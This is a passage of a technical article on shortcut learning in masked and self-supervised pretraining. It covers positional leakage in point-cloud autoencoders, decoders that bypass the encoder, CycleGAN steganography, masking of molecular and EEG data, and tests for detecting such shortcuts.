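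Most of the headline gain over Point-MAE, from 85.18% to 90.35%, comes from data augmentation, the random rotations and other changes applied to the shapes during training. When Xiangdong Zhang and colleagues retrained Point-MAE with their own augmentation, it reached 88.86%, which leaves about 1.5 points for the remedy. Nearly identical versions of this baseline scored 88.65% in their ablation and 88.58% in a later paper, so a difference of two or three tenths of a point means little.

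### Why not just remove the positions?

A simpler remedy would be to withhold the hidden centres and change nothing else. Zha, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried this with a small network of 2.7 million weights in *Pre-training Point Cloud Compact Model with Partial-aware Reconstruction*, and it helped less than pretraining with the centres provided. On the hardest version of ScanObjectNN, the network scored 87.47% without pretraining, 87.86% after pretraining without the hidden centres, and 88.13% after pretraining with them. On a version without background clutter, the figures were 90.71%, 91.22% and 92.43%.

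If all mask tokens are the same and have no positions, every transformer layer treats them identically. The decoder must then give the same output for every hidden patch, so the best it can produce is one compromise shape for the whole object. An ablation of PCP-MAE supports this. When the decoder received centres from a module that had never learned to predict them, accuracy was 84.73%, less than a percentage point above the result without pretraining. The decoder needs positions to know which patch it is restoring, but in a point cloud those positions also carry information about the object's shape.

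Zha and colleagues instead give each hidden patch a different, randomly initialised token. Before each decoder layer, a module updates these tokens with information from the visible patches, and the network must then predict both the centres and the local shapes. This raised accuracy to 88.72% on the hardest version and 93.46% on the one without clutter. On ScanNet, a set of scanned rooms in which the network must find objects, a standard score rose from 47.3 with the leak to 48.7. The new decoder also has more layers and a second target, so we can't credit all of these gains, about 0.6 to 1.4 points, to removing the leak. The decoder no longer depends on centres that would be unknown outside training, so engineers can also use it to complete partial scans.

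### Does the decoder still lean on position?

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Positional Leakage in 3D Masked Autoencoders for Robust Representation Learning*, examined Point-MAE and several of its successors, including PCP-MAE. They compared two gradients of the reconstruction loss, one with respect to the encoder's features $Z$ and the other with respect to the position codes $\pi$, the lists of numbers that represent the centres:

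$$r=\frac{\lVert\nabla_Z\mathcal{L}\rVert}{\lVert\nabla_Z\mathcal{L}\rVert+\lVert\nabla_\pi\mathcal{L}\rVert}.$$

A value below one half means that a small change in the position codes affects the loss more than an equally small change in the features. The gradients for position were larger throughout training, both in Point-MAE and in the earlier remedies. But this ratio depends on the scale of the features. If a network multiplied its features by ten and its decoder divided them by ten, the gradient for the features would be ten times smaller, but the model's output would be the same.

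Their other test adds random noise to a trained model's position codes or to its features and records how much the reconstruction error rises. With $D_x(\sigma)$ as the error when noise of strength $\sigma$ affects input $x$, they define a reliance score:

$$R=\frac{A_\pi}{A_\pi+A_Z},\qquad A_x=\int_0^{\sigma_{\max}}\big[D_x(\sigma)-D_x(0)\big]\,d\sigma .$$

Point-MAE scored 0.87, meaning that noise in the positions caused 87% of the total damage. The newer methods' reconstructions also broke down when the positions were noisy, so Yan and colleagues concluded that the earlier remedies had not removed the problem.

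This conclusion needs some care, because a decoder can rely on position without any leakage. An image decoder would also fail with noisy positions, because the positions specify which patch to restore. In PCP-MAE, the decoder may rely heavily on the predicted centres, but the encoder had to learn to predict them, so training can still be useful.

Yan and colleagues' own method, MPL-MAE, makes the positions less informative by sorting the 64 centres along each axis and replacing every coordinate with its rank. Three centres at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 on the x-axis become 1, 2 and 3, so the decoder receives their order but not the distances between them. Stretching an aeroplane to twice its length leaves its ranks unchanged. However, ranks along three axes still give a distorted outline of the object. Another term in the loss restores some of the information that ranking removed by keeping the distances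 between neighbouring position codes close to their original values. Without that term, accuracy fell by a point.

MPL-MAE also controls when the decoder can use the positions. In each decoder layer, a small gating network switches position information nearly on or off for each token. A leakage term makes the 100%-masking test part of training. The decoder is trained to restore the hidden points from the position codes alone, while the module that produces the codes is trained to prevent this. This is a form of adversarial training, in which two parts of a system have opposing objectives. The term tests the codes only against the current decoder, so a different network might still recover the shape from them.

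The reliance score fell from 0.87 to 0.56 with ranked positions alone, only to 0.81 with gating alone, and to 0.54 with both. The next table compares the three methods. The first two columns are for the hardest version of ScanObjectNN, and the last gives accuracy on ModelNet40, a set of clean computer models in 40 classes, after the researchers added strong noise to the input points.

| Method | Fine-tuned | Frozen encoder, linear classifier | Noisy input |
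|---|---|---|---|
| Point-MAE, same augmentation | 88.58% | 76.5% | 75.6% |
| PCP-MAE | 90.35% | 81.0% | 75.8% |
| MPL-MAE | 90.35% | 82.5% | 80.8% |

MPL-MAE and PCP-MAE tie after fine-tuning. With a frozen encoder, both score well above Point-MAE, and MPL-MAE leads PCP-MAE by 1.5 points. As with images, fine-tuning makes up for much of what the encoder didn't learn in pretraining. The noise results support Yan and colleagues' criticism of PCP-MAE, which was hardly more robust than Point-MAE, although it scored 94.0% without noise and Point-MAE scored 93.2%.

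### Fine detail and skip connections

Skip connections, also called residual connections, give information another path through the network. In a transformer, each step adds its result to its input instead of replacing it, which makes deep networks much easier to train. In image pretraining, these connections also carry the fine detail of the visible patches straight to the encoder's last layer, where engineers would prefer more abstract features.

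Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Connections Harm Self-Supervised Abstract Feature Learning*, weakened these connections inside the encoder of a masked autoencoder. Layer $l$ computes

$$x_{l+1}=\alpha_l\,x_l+f_l(x_l),$$

where $f_l$ is what the layer itself computes and $\alpha_l$ is the strength of the skip connection. In an ordinary network $\alpha_l$ is always 1. Here it falls steadily with depth, from 1 to about 0.6. Over 12 layers these values multiply to less than 0.1, so less than a tenth of the original input reaches the last layer by the direct path.

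Linear-probing accuracy on ImageNet rose from 67.3% to 72.3%. On a subset of 100 classes, it rose from 76.5% to 83.6% for the base network and from 69.2% to 78.5% for a smaller one, so the smaller network with weakened connections was more accurate than the base network without them. Training became unstable when the connections' final strength was 0.4 or lower. Xiao Zhang and colleagues suggest that weaker connections help because the features then vary in fewer independent directions. The correlation was imperfect, since the features at final strengths of 0.7 and 0.8 varied in more directions than those of some less accurate networks.

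Although the method weakens the encoder's own skip connections, it only works with added skip connections from the encoder's early layers to the decoder. The researchers added these so that fine detail could bypass the encoder's last layer. Without them, accuracy on the 100 classes dropped from 83.6% to 61.5%. The decoder needs the exact colours and edges of the visible patches to restore their neighbours. If the last layer is the only route, it has to carry this detail, which is harder when the encoder's skip connections are weakened. A separate route leaves the last layer free for more abstract features.

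These added connections can't carry the answer to the decoder because the encoder never receives the hidden patches. In an autoencoder without a mask, the same connections could carry the whole input to the decoder, and the last layer's features could contain no information about it.

### Decoders that don't need the code

A decoder can also learn to ignore the encoder because it has a better source of information. This happens most easily when the decoder generates text one word at a time and is given the true earlier words during training.

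Researchers first studied the problem in generative models, which they train to produce new text, not to supply an encoder for later tasks. Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, trained a variational autoencoder on sentences. Its encoder turns a sentence $x$ into a probability distribution $q(z\mid x)$ over codes, and its decoder writes the sentence using a code $z$ drawn from that distribution. The loss is

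$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big]+\operatorname{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss for the sentence. The second measures how far the distribution of codes for this sentence differs from $p(z)$, a fixed distribution shared by all sentences. The second term is zero only when the two distributions match, in which case the code is random noise that contains no information about the sentence.

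The second term thus penalizes the model for using the code. In most of Bowman and colleagues' training runs, this term fell to zero and the decoder behaved like an ordinary language model. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) formally defines this failure, known as posterior collapse, as $q(z\mid x)=p(z\mid x)=p(z)$ for every input. Unlike Doersch and colleagues' collapsed network, this model still reaches a near-optimal loss on its training task.

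Bowman and colleagues found two ways to make the model use the code. They set the weight of the second loss term to zero at the start of training and raised it gradually, and they replaced some of the earlier words with a meaningless token. On test sentences, the variational autoencoder had a lower total loss than an ordinary language model only when neither decoder could see any earlier words. With earlier words visible, the language model's loss was 100 per sentence and the autoencoder's was 101, of which 99 came from reconstruction and 2 from the code. Without them, the language model's loss rose to 135 and the autoencoder's rose to 125, of which 110 came from reconstruction and 15 from the code.

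A generative model is meant to produce good text, and weakening the decoder makes that text worse. *Preventing Posterior Collapse with delta-VAEs* (2019) therefore keeps the strong decoder and restricts the encoder to distributions that can never match the fixed prior, so the code always contains some information.

The same failure occurs in pretraining. In *Less is More*, Lu, He and colleagues (2021) wanted an encoder that would represent each passage as a single list of numbers, so that a search engine could find the passages closest to a query. They began with Optimus, an earlier model that joins a BERT encoder to a GPT-2 decoder, and tested it on a large collection of web searches. They scored each query 1 if the right passage came first, 1/2 if it came second, and so on down to tenth place. Optimus averaged 0.244, compared with 0.310 for BERT alone and 0.240 for a traditional keyword-matching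 method. Optimus also gave long passages similar features. Two random passages of 256 or 512 tokens had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means that their features point in the same direction.

Lu and colleagues explain this by splitting the expected loss for the token at position $t$ into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t},h)\big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\operatorname{KL}\big(P(x_t\mid x_{<t},h)\,\Vert\,p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t},h)\big)\Big]+H(x_t\mid x_{<t},h).$$

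Here $h$ is the code for the passage, $x_{<t}$ are the earlier tokens, $P$ is the true distribution and $p_\theta$ is the decoder's distribution. The first part of the loss is the decoder's error, which a powerful decoder can make small whatever $h$ contains. The second is the remaining uncertainty about the next token, which can be small even if $h$ is random, given enough earlier text. A low loss therefore doesn't require an informative code. If the earlier tokens already give the true next token a probability of one half, even a perfect code can reduce the loss on that token by only 0.69 nats.

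To fix this, they pretrained with a weaker decoder, which has three layers and sees only the previous two tokens. In a decoder with full access to earlier text, the features resembled the code at the start of a passage, but the resemblance quickly faded. With the restricted decoder, it stayed about the same throughout. The similarity between random 512-token passages fell to 0.48. The new encoder's search score was 0.329, compared with 0.320 for a BERT trained on the same data and fine-tuned in the same way. With a tenth of the labelled examples, the new encoder scored 0.318, nearly as high as BERT with all of them.

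The survey *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022) calls this failure the bypass effect and describes several later methods that pair a strong encoder with a simple decoder. *Pre-train a Discriminative Text Encoder for Dense Retrieval via Contrastive Span Prediction* (2022) argues that even a weak decoder bypasses the code to some extent, because it still sees some earlier words. Its method has no decoder and trains the encoder to produce similar features for a text and for passages taken from it.

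A deeper decoder helped He and colleagues' image model, so weaker decoders are not better in general. That model's decoder never receives the true pixels of any hidden patch, so extra layers don't give it a new source for the answer. But a text decoder that receives the true earlier words can use extra layers to get more information from them.

### A photograph hidden in a map

Two networks trained together can also pass the answer between them in a form people can't see. The best-known example comes from CycleGAN, a method for translating images from one style to another. Its training is not pretraining, because translation is the end goal, but its loss includes a reconstruction error.

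In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained a CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. A network $F$ turns a photograph into a map, and a network $G$ turns a map into a photograph. Two other networks check whether the results look like real maps and photographs. Training also penalizes the reconstruction error, $\lVert G(F(x))-x\rVert$, which measures how much a photograph $x$ changes when it is turned into a map and back. The designers hoped this would make each map match its photograph, with roads and parks in the same places.

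The reconstructions included details that were not visible in the maps. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The map showed the roof as plain grey, yet the dots reappeared in the right places when $G$ turned the map back into a photograph. When Chu and colleagues increased the map's contrast, they saw a faint pattern in areas that had looked uniform. $F$ had learned to store details of the photograph in this pattern, which $G$ used to reconstruct it.

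The researchers added noise to the maps to find out how the signal worked. Random changes of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too small to notice, disrupted the reconstruction almost as much as any stronger noise. Saving the map as a JPEG file, which discards very fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, spread over two or more pixels, had little effect. Most of the information was therefore in the finest detail, not in the visible map. They also painted a tree into a photograph at two different places and recorded how each tree changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, the model reconstructed a photograph with both trees.

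Chu and colleagues attribute the behaviour to a conflict in the loss. Many photographs correspond to the same map, since a map doesn't show the colour of a roof or the position of every tree. A map without hidden data therefore lacks the information needed to restore the photograph exactly, but the loss rewards exact restoration. They propose, among other remedies, adding a fourth channel to the map's three colour channels, where the networks could store these details without hiding them. This resembles the extra skip connections in Xiao Zhang and colleagues' network, which also carry fine detail along a separate path.

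A standard masked autoencoder can't pass the answer to the decoder in this way, because its encoder never receives the masked patches. In PCP-MAE, however, the centre-predicting module takes these patches as input and passes its output to the decoder. PCP-MAE blocks the gradient from the decoder to this module, so the reconstruction loss can't train the module to encode the answer alongside the positions.

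## Do these shortcuts appear in scientific and sensor data?

Molecules and brain recordings contain regularities as strong as the smoothness of a photograph. Most atoms in a typical molecular pretraining dataset are carbon, and nearby scalp electrodes record almost the same voltage. A model can use these regularities to restore much of the hidden data. It is harder to establish whether this harms the features, because researchers often change the target or the mask to prevent a shortcut without first testing whether the original model used it.

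### Guessing carbon

Researchers usually represent a molecule as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. A graph neural network updates each atom's features using those of the atoms bonded to it, so five layers carry information across five bonds. The standard pretraining task, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2019, hides the chemical elements of about 15% of the atoms, leaves the bonds visible, and trains the network to predict the hidden elements.

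*Mole-BERT* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports that carbon made up 73.93% of the atoms in the molecules used for this task, nitrogen 10.99% and oxygen 10.82%. A model that always answers "carbon" is therefore right 74% of the time. If it outputs the element frequencies as its probabilities, its loss is about 0.89, the same as for a choice among 2.4 equally likely elements. By comparison, BERT has to choose among about 30,000 tokens.

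In most of the remaining cases, a model can identify the hidden atom from its visible bonds and neighbours. An atom bonded to four others is almost certainly carbon, because nitrogen usually forms three bonds and oxygen two. *Relative Molecule Self-Attention Transformer* (2021) points out that usually only one type of atom fits a given place, and argues that hiding atoms therefore teaches a model little. In Xia and colleagues' experiment, accuracy at predicting hidden atoms quickly levelled off at about 96%, whereas BERT's accuracy at predicting hidden words reaches only about 70%.

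At 96% accuracy, the network makes about 85% fewer errors than it would by always guessing carbon, so it must learn which elements fit which surroundings. This is real chemistry, but the network could get much of it from simple rules about how many bonds each element forms. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethinking Tokenizer and Decoder in Masked Graph Modeling for Molecules* that a molecule's properties depend largely on groups of atoms, such as the benzene ring, which makes a molecule more stable.

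Bond attributes can also reveal a hidden atom directly if they contain information about the atoms the bond joins. To prevent one of its comparison models from copying these values, *Molecule Attention Transformer* (2020) hid the attributes of every bond attached to a hidden atom.

### Changing what the network must predict

Xia and colleagues kept the random mask and changed the target. They first trained a separate network to sort atoms into 512 classes according to their surroundings, with 128 classes each for carbon, nitrogen and oxygen and the rest for all other elements. Carbon atoms in aldehyde and ester groups, which give molecules different properties, can then fall into different classes. The network being pretrained must predict each hidden atom's class, so recognising an atom as carbon is no longer enough.

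They fine-tuned the networks on eight datasets of molecular properties, such as toxicity. The score is the chance that a model ranks a random molecule with the property above a random one without it, so guessing gives 50%. The average was 67.15% without pretraining, 70.81% after predicting atom types and 72.16% after predicting the new classes. Predicting atom types, the easy task, provided most of the benefit. The number of classes doesn't fully explain the further gain, since 128 classes, about as many as there are elements, still gave 71.42%.

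Xia and colleagues also blame atom types for negative transfer, in which pretraining makes later results worse. Their evidence is weak because predicting atom types lowered the score on only two of the eight datasets, by 0.2 and 0.5 points, and repeated runs varied by more than that.

*Self-Supervised Learning on Molecular Graphs* (Yang, Thost and Ma, 2025) retested the new classes, varying the target, the mask and the encoder separately, and found a smaller benefit. The table gives average scores on the seven classification datasets that both groups used. GIN is a graph network of the kind described above, and GraphGPS adds attention between all the atoms in a molecule.

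| Target | GIN, Xia and colleagues | GIN, retest | GraphGPS, retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 68.4% | 68.4% | 64.9% |
| Atom types | 70.4% | 70.1% | 71.4% |
| Learned classes | 71.7% | 70.8% | 71.3% |
| Motifs | – | 71.3% | 72.9% |

The learned classes were 1.3 points better than atom types in the original experiment and 0.7 points better in the retest with the same type of network. The advantage disappeared with GraphGPS. On four tasks that require predicting a number, such as solubility, GraphGPS had an average error of 1.19 with the learned classes, 1.08 with atom types and 1.15 without pretraining.

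The best target in the retest was the motif, a recurring group of atoms such as a ring. The program hides half of the atoms in a motif, and the network must identify the whole group. With GraphGPS, predicting motifs also reduced the average error on the numerical tasks to 0.97. Jiannan Yang and colleagues measured how much information each target contains about the properties, independently of any network, and found that motifs contain the most. The learned classes contained more information than atom types but did not improve the scores correspondingly, so a harder and more informative target does not guarantee better features.

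Atom types can also work well as a prediction target with a different decoder. GraphMAE (2022) still predicts atom types, but its decoder is a graph network and its loss gives less weight to easy atoms. In Xia and colleagues' own comparison, it averaged 72.30%, slightly higher than the average with their new classes. GraphMAE also erases the encoder's features for the hidden atoms before decoding. Otherwise the encoder, which processes the hidden atoms as mask tokens, can predict the missing elements itself and use its last layers to do so.

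Liu and colleagues found that this erasure, together with a sufficiently powerful decoder, improved the encoder's features. They also found that a useful target need not come from a trained network. A fixed formula that combines each atom's features with those of its direct neighbours matched or outperformed trained tokenizers and chemists' motifs. This result partly conflicts with the retest, in which motifs performed best, but the retest did not include the fixed formula.

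### Hiding whole groups of atoms

A different mask might also make guessing harder. When the program hides one carbon of a benzene ring, it can easily infer the missing atom from the other five. *Motif-aware Attribute Masking for Molecular Graph Pre-training* (2023) therefore hides every atom in a motif. Jiannan Yang and colleagues tested this mask without the original method's additional loss. Pretraining took about 220% longer than with randomly chosen atoms, and the results were no better. Masks that favour well-connected atoms and masks chosen by a learned network brought no consistent gain either.

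They think this is because the network still only has to identify elements, which remains a local task even when a whole motif is missing. The visible bonds also still outline the ring. Hiding more of the molecule helps only up to a point. *BiScale-GTR* (2026), which hides chemical fragments instead of single atoms, performed worse at masking ratios of 10% and 30% than at a ratio in between. The best ratio for photographs was much higher, at about 75%.

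### Electrodes that record the same signal

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages at electrodes on the scalp. The skull blurs the brain's electrical activity, so nearby electrodes record overlapping mixtures of it. Doctors and researchers use the recordings to detect seizures, classify sleep stages and decode imagined movements.

Choi, Kim and Jeong (2026), in *CABrain*, pretrained a transformer on hospital recordings from 19 electrodes. They cut each 30-second recording into one-second patches, 570 in all, set half of them to zero, and trained the network to restore the missing voltages. On average, each electrode has a correlation of at least 0.5 with about six of the other 18. When patches are hidden at random, the chance that all six are missing at the same moment is about 1 in 64, so the network can nearly always use a correlated electrode. Successive seconds from one electrode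 are often similar too, but less reliably, because the signal can change abruptly.

Choi and colleagues suspect that a network trained this way neglects weakly correlated electrodes and changes over time. Their mask therefore nearly empties some seconds while leaving the seconds around them mostly visible. The program hides one patch at a time. It first chooses a second $t$ with a probability proportional to

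$$\sum_j u_j\,K\!\left(\frac{t-j}{h}\right),$$

where $u_j$ is the number of patches still visible in second $j$, $K$ is a bell-shaped curve, and the bandwidth $h$ sets the width of the curve. It then hides one of the visible patches in that second.

Suppose one second has 2 visible patches and the seconds on either side have 15 each. An ordinary random mask would give it a weight of 2. If the curve assigns half its weight to that second and a quarter to each neighbour, the weight becomes 8.5, so the program is likely to mask more of that second. If the neighbours also have only 2 visible patches, the weight stays at 2. This discourages long gaps, across which the network could no longer use changes in the signal over time.

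### What the EEG masks achieved

Choi and colleagues fine-tuned their networks on ten datasets and compared several masks, each with a masking ratio of 50%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each class.

| What the program hides | Mean balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Patches chosen by the adaptive mask | 66.0% |
| Random patches | 65.0% |
| 10–90% of the patches in chosen seconds | 63.9% |
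| All patches in chosen seconds | 63.4% |
| 30–70% of the patches in chosen seconds | 63.0% |
| All patches from chosen electrodes | 61.6% |

Hiding whole seconds lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, even though it prevents the network from copying from other electrodes at the same moment. This suggests that such copying is not the main obstacle. The poor result for hiding whole electrodes fits the suspected shortcut better, because that mask usually leaves a correlated electrode visible throughout the recording and removes the missing electrode's own past and future.

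The adaptive mask's advantage over random patches is only one point, and the comparison is not well controlled. The random-patch figures come from CBraMod, the earlier model that CABrain builds on. Choi and colleagues kept CBraMod's settings except for the learning rate, which they chose separately for each dataset, so better tuning could explain some or all of the gain.

The results for other bandwidths add to this doubt. Average accuracy was 66.0% at the chosen bandwidth of 0.5, but between 61.4% and 63.7% at the four other values, all below the 65.0% for random patches. The smallest bandwidth, 0.1, makes the mask most similar to a random one, yet accuracy there was only 62.3%. Either small departures from a random mask lower accuracy considerably, or other differences in training change it by more than the one-point gain.

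The adaptive mask also raised the training loss, with especially large errors in the nearly empty seconds. This suggests that the network relies on other electrodes to restore a missing patch. Choi and colleagues assumed that a network trained with random masks fails to learn the rest of the signal, but this result does not establish that, and they did not test it separately.

### A network against interpolation

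*ZUNA* (Warner, Mago and colleagues, 2026) compared a trained network with spherical-spline interpolation, a low-level method that is standard in EEG software. Interpolation estimates a missing channel by fitting a smooth surface to the voltages at the remaining electrodes, using only their positions and the assumption of smoothness. The network, also called ZUNA, has 380 million weights and was trained on about two million channel-hours of recordings from 208 datasets. Its training hides whole channels, sometimes all but one, and gives the network the position of each missing electrode.

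ZUNA restored missing channels more accurately than the spline on every dataset tested. The difference was smallest for recordings with 255 electrodes, where the spline did very well when few channels were missing. When recordings had fewer electrodes, or when the researchers removed up to 90% of the channels, the spline's error rose steeply and ZUNA's rose much less.

A model can therefore reconstruct much of a dense recording from smoothness alone, so learning anything else may reduce the pretraining loss only a little. The results also show that ZUNA does more than fit a smooth surface. However, it could beat the spline just by learning which distant electrodes vary together, and this need not produce features that help detect a seizure. Warner and colleagues measured only reconstruction, so their experiment does not show whether ZUNA learned such features. A regression fitted to the same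 recordings would also be a stronger baseline than the spline, which is a fixed formula.

One purpose of ZUNA is to replace channels that are missing or too noisy to use, for instance because an electrode has shifted. Learning which electrodes vary together is the intended solution for that purpose. Warner and colleagues warn that the network can also produce plausible but false signals, and advise users to treat restored channels as estimates, especially in medical decisions.

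ZUNA's decoder could also get the answer from its own input. The decoder uses diffusion, meaning it learns to remove noise from a signal in steps. During training, it receives the true signal of each hidden channel mixed with noise. When there is little noise, it could clean up the signal without help from the encoder. Warner and colleagues found similar performance when they gave the decoder pure noise for the hidden channels, so this leak apparently made little difference to reconstruction.

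CABrain avoids a related leak. In one version, a small graph network computes a position code for each patch from the patches of correlated electrodes. The network runs after masking, because codes computed from the complete recording could carry the hidden voltages into the transformer.

### Features that depend on the mask

*DARE-EEG* (Shao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different failure, in which the encoder's features might reflect which patches are missing more than what the brain was doing. This could happen because two masks may leave very different parts of the same recording visible. DARE-EEG encodes each recording under two masks that overlap by 20% to 80%, and adds two terms to the reconstruction loss. One pulls the two sets of features together and pushes those of different recordings apart. The other keeps the features of the masked recording close to those of the complete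 one.

Shao and colleagues support this design with a theoretical argument that features should not depend on the mask. Higher scores on later tasks would not be enough to confirm that earlier encoders had this fault, because a contrastive term like this one can produce useful features even when reconstruction has no such problem.

### Overlapping patches of muscle activity

Cutting muscle signals into overlapping patches can leak the data a network is supposed to predict. *Re-JEPA* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracks hand movements from 16 channels of electrical activity measured on the skin. It cuts each channel into 100-millisecond patches, with a new patch starting every 40 milliseconds. The patches immediately before and after any given patch therefore together contain all of its samples. If the program hid single patches, the network could copy the missing signal exactly from their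 neighbors.

Re-JEPA instead selects rectangles in the raw signal, each covering some channels for some period, and hides every patch that touches one, so no visible patch contains samples from inside a rectangle. A little leakage remains at the edges, where a hidden patch may extend beyond the rectangle and overlap a visible patch.

The network predicts latent targets for the hidden patches and reconstructs the strength and phase of the signal's frequencies. Adding this reconstruction reduced joint-angle error after fine-tuning by 4.6% for new users, 8.4% for new kinds of movement and 7.0% for both together, compared with predicting latent targets alone. These figures measure the effect of the added reconstruction loss, not the mask. Yijian Yang and colleagues had expected fine detail to help because small differences in the signal can correspond to small hand movements.

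## How can one tell that a model has taken a shortcut?

Much of the evidence for shortcuts is indirect. For example, a model may score better on a later task after researchers change the mask or target used in pretraining. The training loss alone doesn't show whether a model has taken a shortcut, since Balestriero and LeCun found that networks with equal loss differed greatly in accuracy. More direct tests add something to the model or its input, or remove something, and measure the effect.

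### Removing the encoder's information

To check whether a decoder can restore the input by itself, researchers can train a second decoder that receives everything the first one did except the encoder's features. Let $L_{\text{full}}$ be the error of the complete model, $L_{\text{none}}$ the error of the second decoder, and $L_0$ the error of the best constant guess. The share of the improvement that needs no encoder is

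$$s=\frac{L_0-L_{\text{none}}}{L_0-L_{\text{full}}}.$$

With errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, $s$ is 0.7/0.8, or about 88%. Xiangdong Zhang and colleagues' experiment with fully masked point clouds was a test of this type, though without the numbers. A quicker version keeps the trained decoder and gives it features from a different object. The error may then rise only because the decoder was never trained on mismatched features and positions. Yan and colleagues' gradient test also avoids retraining, but its result depends on the scale of the features.

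This test detects leakage but not interpolation. In a masked autoencoder for photographs, $s$ would be about zero even if the encoder passed on only the colours of the visible patches.

### Comparing the model with a fixed algorithm

Interpolation is easier to detect, because one can run an interpolation algorithm on the same masked inputs and compare its error with the model's. If the errors are close, the model's low loss is not evidence that it does more than interpolate. Running the algorithm before training can also help in choosing masks.

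The model's errors are worth comparing with those of interpolation patch by patch, because an average over all patches can hide differences between them. For example, a model might do no better than interpolation on sky but much better on eyes.

Comparing a model's reconstruction loss with that of interpolation does not settle whether the model has learned good features. A model that beats interpolation may only be better at continuing textures, or may have learned which distant signals vary together, as Warner and colleagues' EEG network did. A model that only equals interpolation may still have good features, because recognising objects sometimes lowers the loss only slightly.

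### Disturbing a suspected cue

When researchers suspect a particular cue, they can remove it and see whether performance drops. Doersch and colleagues did this with colour fringes, and Chu and colleagues with the faint patterns hidden in maps. A drop shows that the network uses the cue, as long as removing it did not damage other information or make the input unlike anything in training. To find out whether the cue also made the features worse, researchers have to pretrain the model again without it.

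The opposite approach is to keep the cue and remove everything else. Hjelkrem-Tan, Aasan and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations*, gave networks 50,000 synthetic images made of noise and smooth gradients. These images show no objects, but their patches have the same positions as those of a photograph. The researchers split each network's patch features into principal components and recorded how often each component was positive at each position. If $P$ is this frequency for photographs and $Q$ the frequency for noise, the score at one position is

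$$\frac{2\,[PQ+(1-P)(1-Q)]}{\sqrt{P^2+(1-P)^2}+\sqrt{Q^2+(1-Q)^2}}.$$

The score is 1 if the component is always positive for both kinds of image, and 0 if it is always positive for one kind and never for the other. If it is positive for half the images of each kind, the score is 0.71, because such a component may or may not depend on content.

All six networks trained with masks had at least two components that scored above 0.75 over the whole image. The top two distinguished left from right and top from bottom. The two networks trained without masks had no components that scored above 0.75. One of these was DINO, which learns to give matching features to different crops of a photograph, and the other learned from labels.

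A component that encodes position may be harmless, so Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues removed the high-scoring components and tested the features again. They classified ImageNet photographs by comparing each photograph's patches with the most similar labelled patches. Accuracy for the masked autoencoder rose only from 59.30% to 60.62%. Some networks improved more at outlining the main object in a picture. For CAPI, a masked model that predicts learned features, overlap with the true outline rose from 66% to 78%.

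They warn that a trained classifier can hide this problem by learning to ignore the position components. For the same reason, these components do little harm to anyone who trains a classifier.

### Probing for colour and for class

Linear probes can test for low-level detail as well as meaning. One probe might use the frozen features to predict a patch's average colour or position, and another might use them to predict the object's class. An encoder that only helps to interpolate should do well on colour and badly on class. Good scores on both would not suggest a shortcut.

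However, a powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the features. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this with features from ELMo, an early language model. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which a probe could learn only by memorising it.

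| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% |

The larger probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and over 21 points on the random one, so its high score is much weaker evidence about the features. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used a similar control on models trained on sequences of symbols. Probes for parity stayed within 0.2 points of 50% when labels were shuffled between sequences, but reached almost 100% with the real labels.

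Random labels are a less useful control for photographs than for words. Words recur in the test set, so a probe can reuse the labels it memorised, but a random label for one photograph does not help with another. A better control for photographs is to train the same probe on an encoder with random weights, which shows how much the probe can achieve without pretraining.

### Planting a cue

Researchers can add a cue themselves instead of guessing which one matters. In *Zero-Flow Encoders*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put a square of random coloured pixels in the top-left corner of each training image, covering a ninth of its area. Every image had its own square, which stayed the same throughout training.

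They compared three methods. SimCLR is a contrastive method whose loss also requires it to tell each image's two views apart from those of other images. The zero-flow encoder, their own method, also uses two views and trains the features of one view to contain everything in that view that helps predict the other. The third is a small masked autoencoder with a masking ratio of 75%. The table gives linear-probing accuracy on clean test images, with the change relative to pretraining on clean images in brackets.

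| Dataset | SimCLR | Masked autoencoder | Zero-flow encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 10.00% (−60.23) | 56.14% (+0.65) | 52.21% (+2.41) |
| TinyImagenet | 0.50% (−30.63) | 18.75% (−0.24) | 16.60% (+0.50) |
| ImageNet-1K | 0.10% (−15.18) | 8.1% (−0.2) | 7.01% (+0.82) |

These datasets have 10, 200 and 1,000 classes, so SimCLR's accuracy fell exactly to chance on all three. The square identifies each image, and SimCLR needs nothing more to minimize its loss. On another dataset, CIFAR-10, SimCLR's loss dropped almost to zero soon after Wang and colleagues added the squares. On clean images, SimCLR had been the best of the three methods.

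The masked autoencoder hardly changed, but this cue could not have helped it much. The pixels in the square are independent of one another, so the visible ones don't help predict the hidden ones. The best guess for a hidden part of the square in a new image is uniform grey. The experiment therefore shows that masked autoencoders resist a cue that identifies the image, not that they resist shortcuts in general. A fair test would plant a cue that makes reconstruction easier, such as faint dots in each patch that encode the colours of the patches around it.

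There are other reasons for caution. The masked autoencoder was a transformer, while the other two methods used a small convolutional network. All the ImageNet accuracies were very low, so larger models might behave differently. A planted cue can only show that a method is vulnerable, because real photographs may contain nothing like it.

### Why the choice of probe changes the ranking

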